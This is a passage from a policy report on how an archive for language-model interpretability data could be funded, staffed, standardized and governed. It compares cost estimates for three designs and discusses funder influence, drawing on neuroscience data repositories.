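NWB warned that it would have to dissolve the team if it lost the grant. Even a format that many people use can lose its funding; by NWB's own count, 231 publications have reused data in the format. Some work continues on smaller grants. Maryann Martone, who took part in the early planning, told The Transmitter that the most sustainable projects have several sources of money, but that "nobody has solved the sustainability problem".

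Part of the difficulty is the budget of the BRAIN Initiative, the NIH program behind all three projects. The budget peaked at $680 million in 2023, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*. It then fell by about 40% in 2024 and again in 2025, before rising slightly in 2026. One of the program's two funding sources ends after 2026, which will cut another $195 million unless Congress replaces it. In the spring, 150 organizations asked Congress to do so.

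The archives themselves seem safer. NIH gave OpenNeuro $1.63 million in 2023 and 11% less in 2024, a much smaller drop than in the program's budget. OpenGrants lists a 2026 renewal of about $1 million for NEMAR, an archive of electrical and magnetic recordings of the brain. The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) also wants to keep funding such archives. NIMH's *BRAIN Initiative* counts eight since 2017, holding nearly 14 petabytes. In a March forecast, NIMH (2026) expects to make ten awards in the next round.

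A funder can see what it would lose if an archive closed, but maintaining a format benefits thousands of users who never pay for it. Interpretability formats may need even more maintenance, since TransformerLens and SAELens have both renamed settings within the past two years. A store's budget should therefore cover maintenance of the format and the software that reads it.

NIH also helps with depositors' costs. Its *BRAIN Data Repository Requirements* tells applicants to budget for preparing and transferring data. Funders of interpretability research could do the same for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars per project, which might get more data into a store than paying for extra curators.

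### Three possible designs

A central archive would hold raw activations. A curated archive would hold dictionaries, feature records and a small reference set of activations for checking that a model is running correctly. A registry would hold only an index of files stored on Hugging Face, Neuronpedia and elsewhere.

The costs below are rough estimates made for this comparison. They assume $200,000 a year per full-time employee, including benefits and overhead. NSF is funding FabAID, a new network of data services, which CHTC's *NSF announces investment to shape the nation’s future data backbone* describes as a $24.5 million project with more than 15 full-time employees. Over five years, that is at most $327,000 per employee per year, which also has to cover the project's other expenses.

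| | Activation archive | Curated archive | Registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 5 petabytes | 50 terabytes | a few gigabytes |
| Full-time staff | 8 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Staff cost per year | $1.6 million | $1 million | $300,000 |
| Storage and downloads | $120,000 to $900,000 | $18,000 | under $5,000 |
| GPUs | little | $210,000 | none |
| Total per year | $1.7 to $2.5 million | $1.2 million | $300,000 |

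Five petabytes is less than a quarter of what DeepMind stored for Gemma Scope, and would hold the activations of about 43 layers the size of those in Gemma 2 9B. The lower storage figure is for two copies on the archive's own disks, and the higher one is for a single copy at Cloudflare, with free downloads. Three people would look after the disks and network, two would write software, two would help depositors and check for private text, and one would manage the project. Computing the activations would cost about another $220,000 at the rate of Goodfire's run on Kimi K2 Thinking.

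Fifty terabytes is ten times what Neuronpedia holds now. Reference activations for a thousand tokens from each of a hundred models the size of Gemma 2 9B would add only 180 gigabytes. The storage cost again assumes two copies at Cloudflare's price. Eight GPUs at $3 an hour would run test inputs and let visitors try the models. The staff would be two engineers, two curators who know the research, and one person for administration and user support.

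The curated archive would cost five times what Lin asked for in 2024, although Neuronpedia already does much of the same work. Five employees may therefore be too many, but Neuronpedia may also have been cheap only because one person was working 70 hours a week. Adding or removing two employees would change the total by $400,000, which is more than the combined cost of all the storage and GPUs.

A registry could start with the two-kilobyte record described in the section on formats. A million of these would fit on a phone. One engineer would maintain the index and a program that checks every link, and a half-time editor would handle disputes and missing information. This staffing would not cover training or help with conversion, which took up a large part of the NWB grant. Persuading reluctant laboratories to take part would require a bigger budget.

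NSF is one possible funder. In 2026 it announced new data projects, including FabAID, which will connect existing repositories and computing centers. Another project, described in NSF's *Transitioning the National Science Data Fabric Pilot into a National Operational Cyberinfrastructure*, received $9 million to help researchers whose institutions can't manage large amounts of data. An activation archive could perhaps use these services instead of buying its own disks, but it would still have to pay curators.

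A donor could also provide an endowment. At a payout of 4% a year, $30 million would support the curated archive indefinitely and $7.5 million would support the registry. Few donors would commit that much to a field whose methods change every year, so a five-year grant with a review in the fourth year is more realistic. The review should come early enough for another group to copy the data before the grant ends.

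### Who decides on the standard?

At present, whoever writes the most popular software largely decides the standard. Lin chose the hook points for interp-engine and expects to keep maintaining them because Neuronpedia depends on the engine. This approach is quick, and software supports the standard from the first day. But other groups have no vote, and the standard could change again if Neuronpedia's needs change.

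An activation archive would have the least room for trial and error, because rewriting five petabytes in a new layout would be slow and expensive. The laboratories that produce large recordings and the developers of the main libraries would need to agree on a layout before the archive accepted any data.

A curated archive can change its format more easily. It could follow the open drafting procedure that brain-imaging researchers use for BIDS. The format's core should be small, with the model version, hook point, scaling and a test input. Labels change too quickly for this procedure, so the archive could standardize only the link between a label and its latent, and let each group describe its own labeling method.

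A registry has little power to enforce its standard. It can refuse an entry with missing fields, but the file stays online and people can still use it. The standard would matter mainly if SAELens and similar libraries read the registry's records directly, because researchers would then have to fill them in correctly for their dictionaries to load.

### Correcting and retiring entries

Some mistakes are easy to fix once someone has the job of fixing them. The wrong training text on Neuronpedia and the wrong widths in SAELens' list were errors only in the descriptions, and the files themselves were fine. Even a registry could correct such entries and keep a history of the changes.

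Mistakes in the data are harder to handle. Suppose a developer discovers that a library read the wrong hook point and that 30 dictionaries were trained on its output. A curated archive should keep the faulty versions, because published papers cite them, but mark them as faulty and link to the replacements. Keeping an old 300-megabyte dictionary would cost about five cents a year. The archive could also search its records for every label and experiment based on the faulty dictionaries and notify their authors.

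Keeping faulty raw activations in full would be wasteful. Storing those from one layer of Gemma 2 9B at Cloudflare would cost more than $20,000 a year. The archive could keep the activations for a thousand tokens, the record and an explanation of the error, and delete the rest. Researchers could still find out whether an old result had used the faulty data.

A registry can only warn people. If the owner of a file deletes it, the registry has no copy to offer. When owners register a file, the registry could ask for permission to send a copy to a second host, at least for dictionaries that papers cite.

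Disputed labels need a different procedure because experts can disagree about them. Neuronpedia lets users vote on explanations and add their own, and doesn't guarantee that anything on the site is correct. Votes favor labels that sound convincing. It would be better to rank labels by how well they predict activations on new text and difficult counterexamples, and to keep the lower-ranked labels visible. The exception is private text, which the store has to delete completely, and the history should record only that a deletion took place.

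### When a laboratory pays for the store

Laboratories have the most money and the best knowledge of their own models, so any store will probably depend partly on them. They also have an interest in what people learn from it about those models. Suppose a curator labels a latent in a company's new model "misleading the user", and the company objects. If the company pays a third of the curator's salary, others may doubt the outcome even if the objection is correct.

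A mild version of this problem has already occurred. Decode asked for money to make 40 million feature pages for Gemma Scope. According to Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*, Nanda, whose team had made Gemma Scope's dictionaries, suggested the application and expected to fund at least part of the work. Chen said the public description was sparse. Lin replied that Google DeepMind might not have wanted some details revealed, then decided there was no reason to withhold them and added them. Nobody seems to have done anything improper, and the pages have been useful to many researchers. But Lin had withheld the details without a request from DeepMind, and rules against interference wouldn't prevent that.

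Anthropic, by contrast, isn't paying for descriptions of its own products. It supports Neuronpedia and has invested in Goodfire, but Neuronpedia hosts no Claude models. Anthropic could still influence which methods people use, since five of the nine releases that Neuronpedia features come from Anthropic or its fellowship program. This may be because Anthropic has published many popular tools, and two of the other four come from Google DeepMind.

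Several rules would reduce the risk. A store could cap each company's contribution at a quarter of its budget, or about $300,000 for the curated archive. It would then need at least four funders, and losing one wouldn't close it. Employees of a laboratory could comment on entries about its models but not decide on them, and the store could publish every request to change or remove an entry. NDIF's advisory board, which has no members from AI companies, would be a reasonable starting point, though a store's board would need the power to make decisions.

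Open licenses also limit a funder's influence. *Decode* describes Neuronpedia's code and data as free to reuse under the MIT license, so anyone who disagrees with how Decode runs the site can start another with the same code and data. Outsiders can also rerun the experiment behind a disputed label, but usually only if the model is open. If it is closed, the company that pays for the entry would usually also be the only source of evidence against it.
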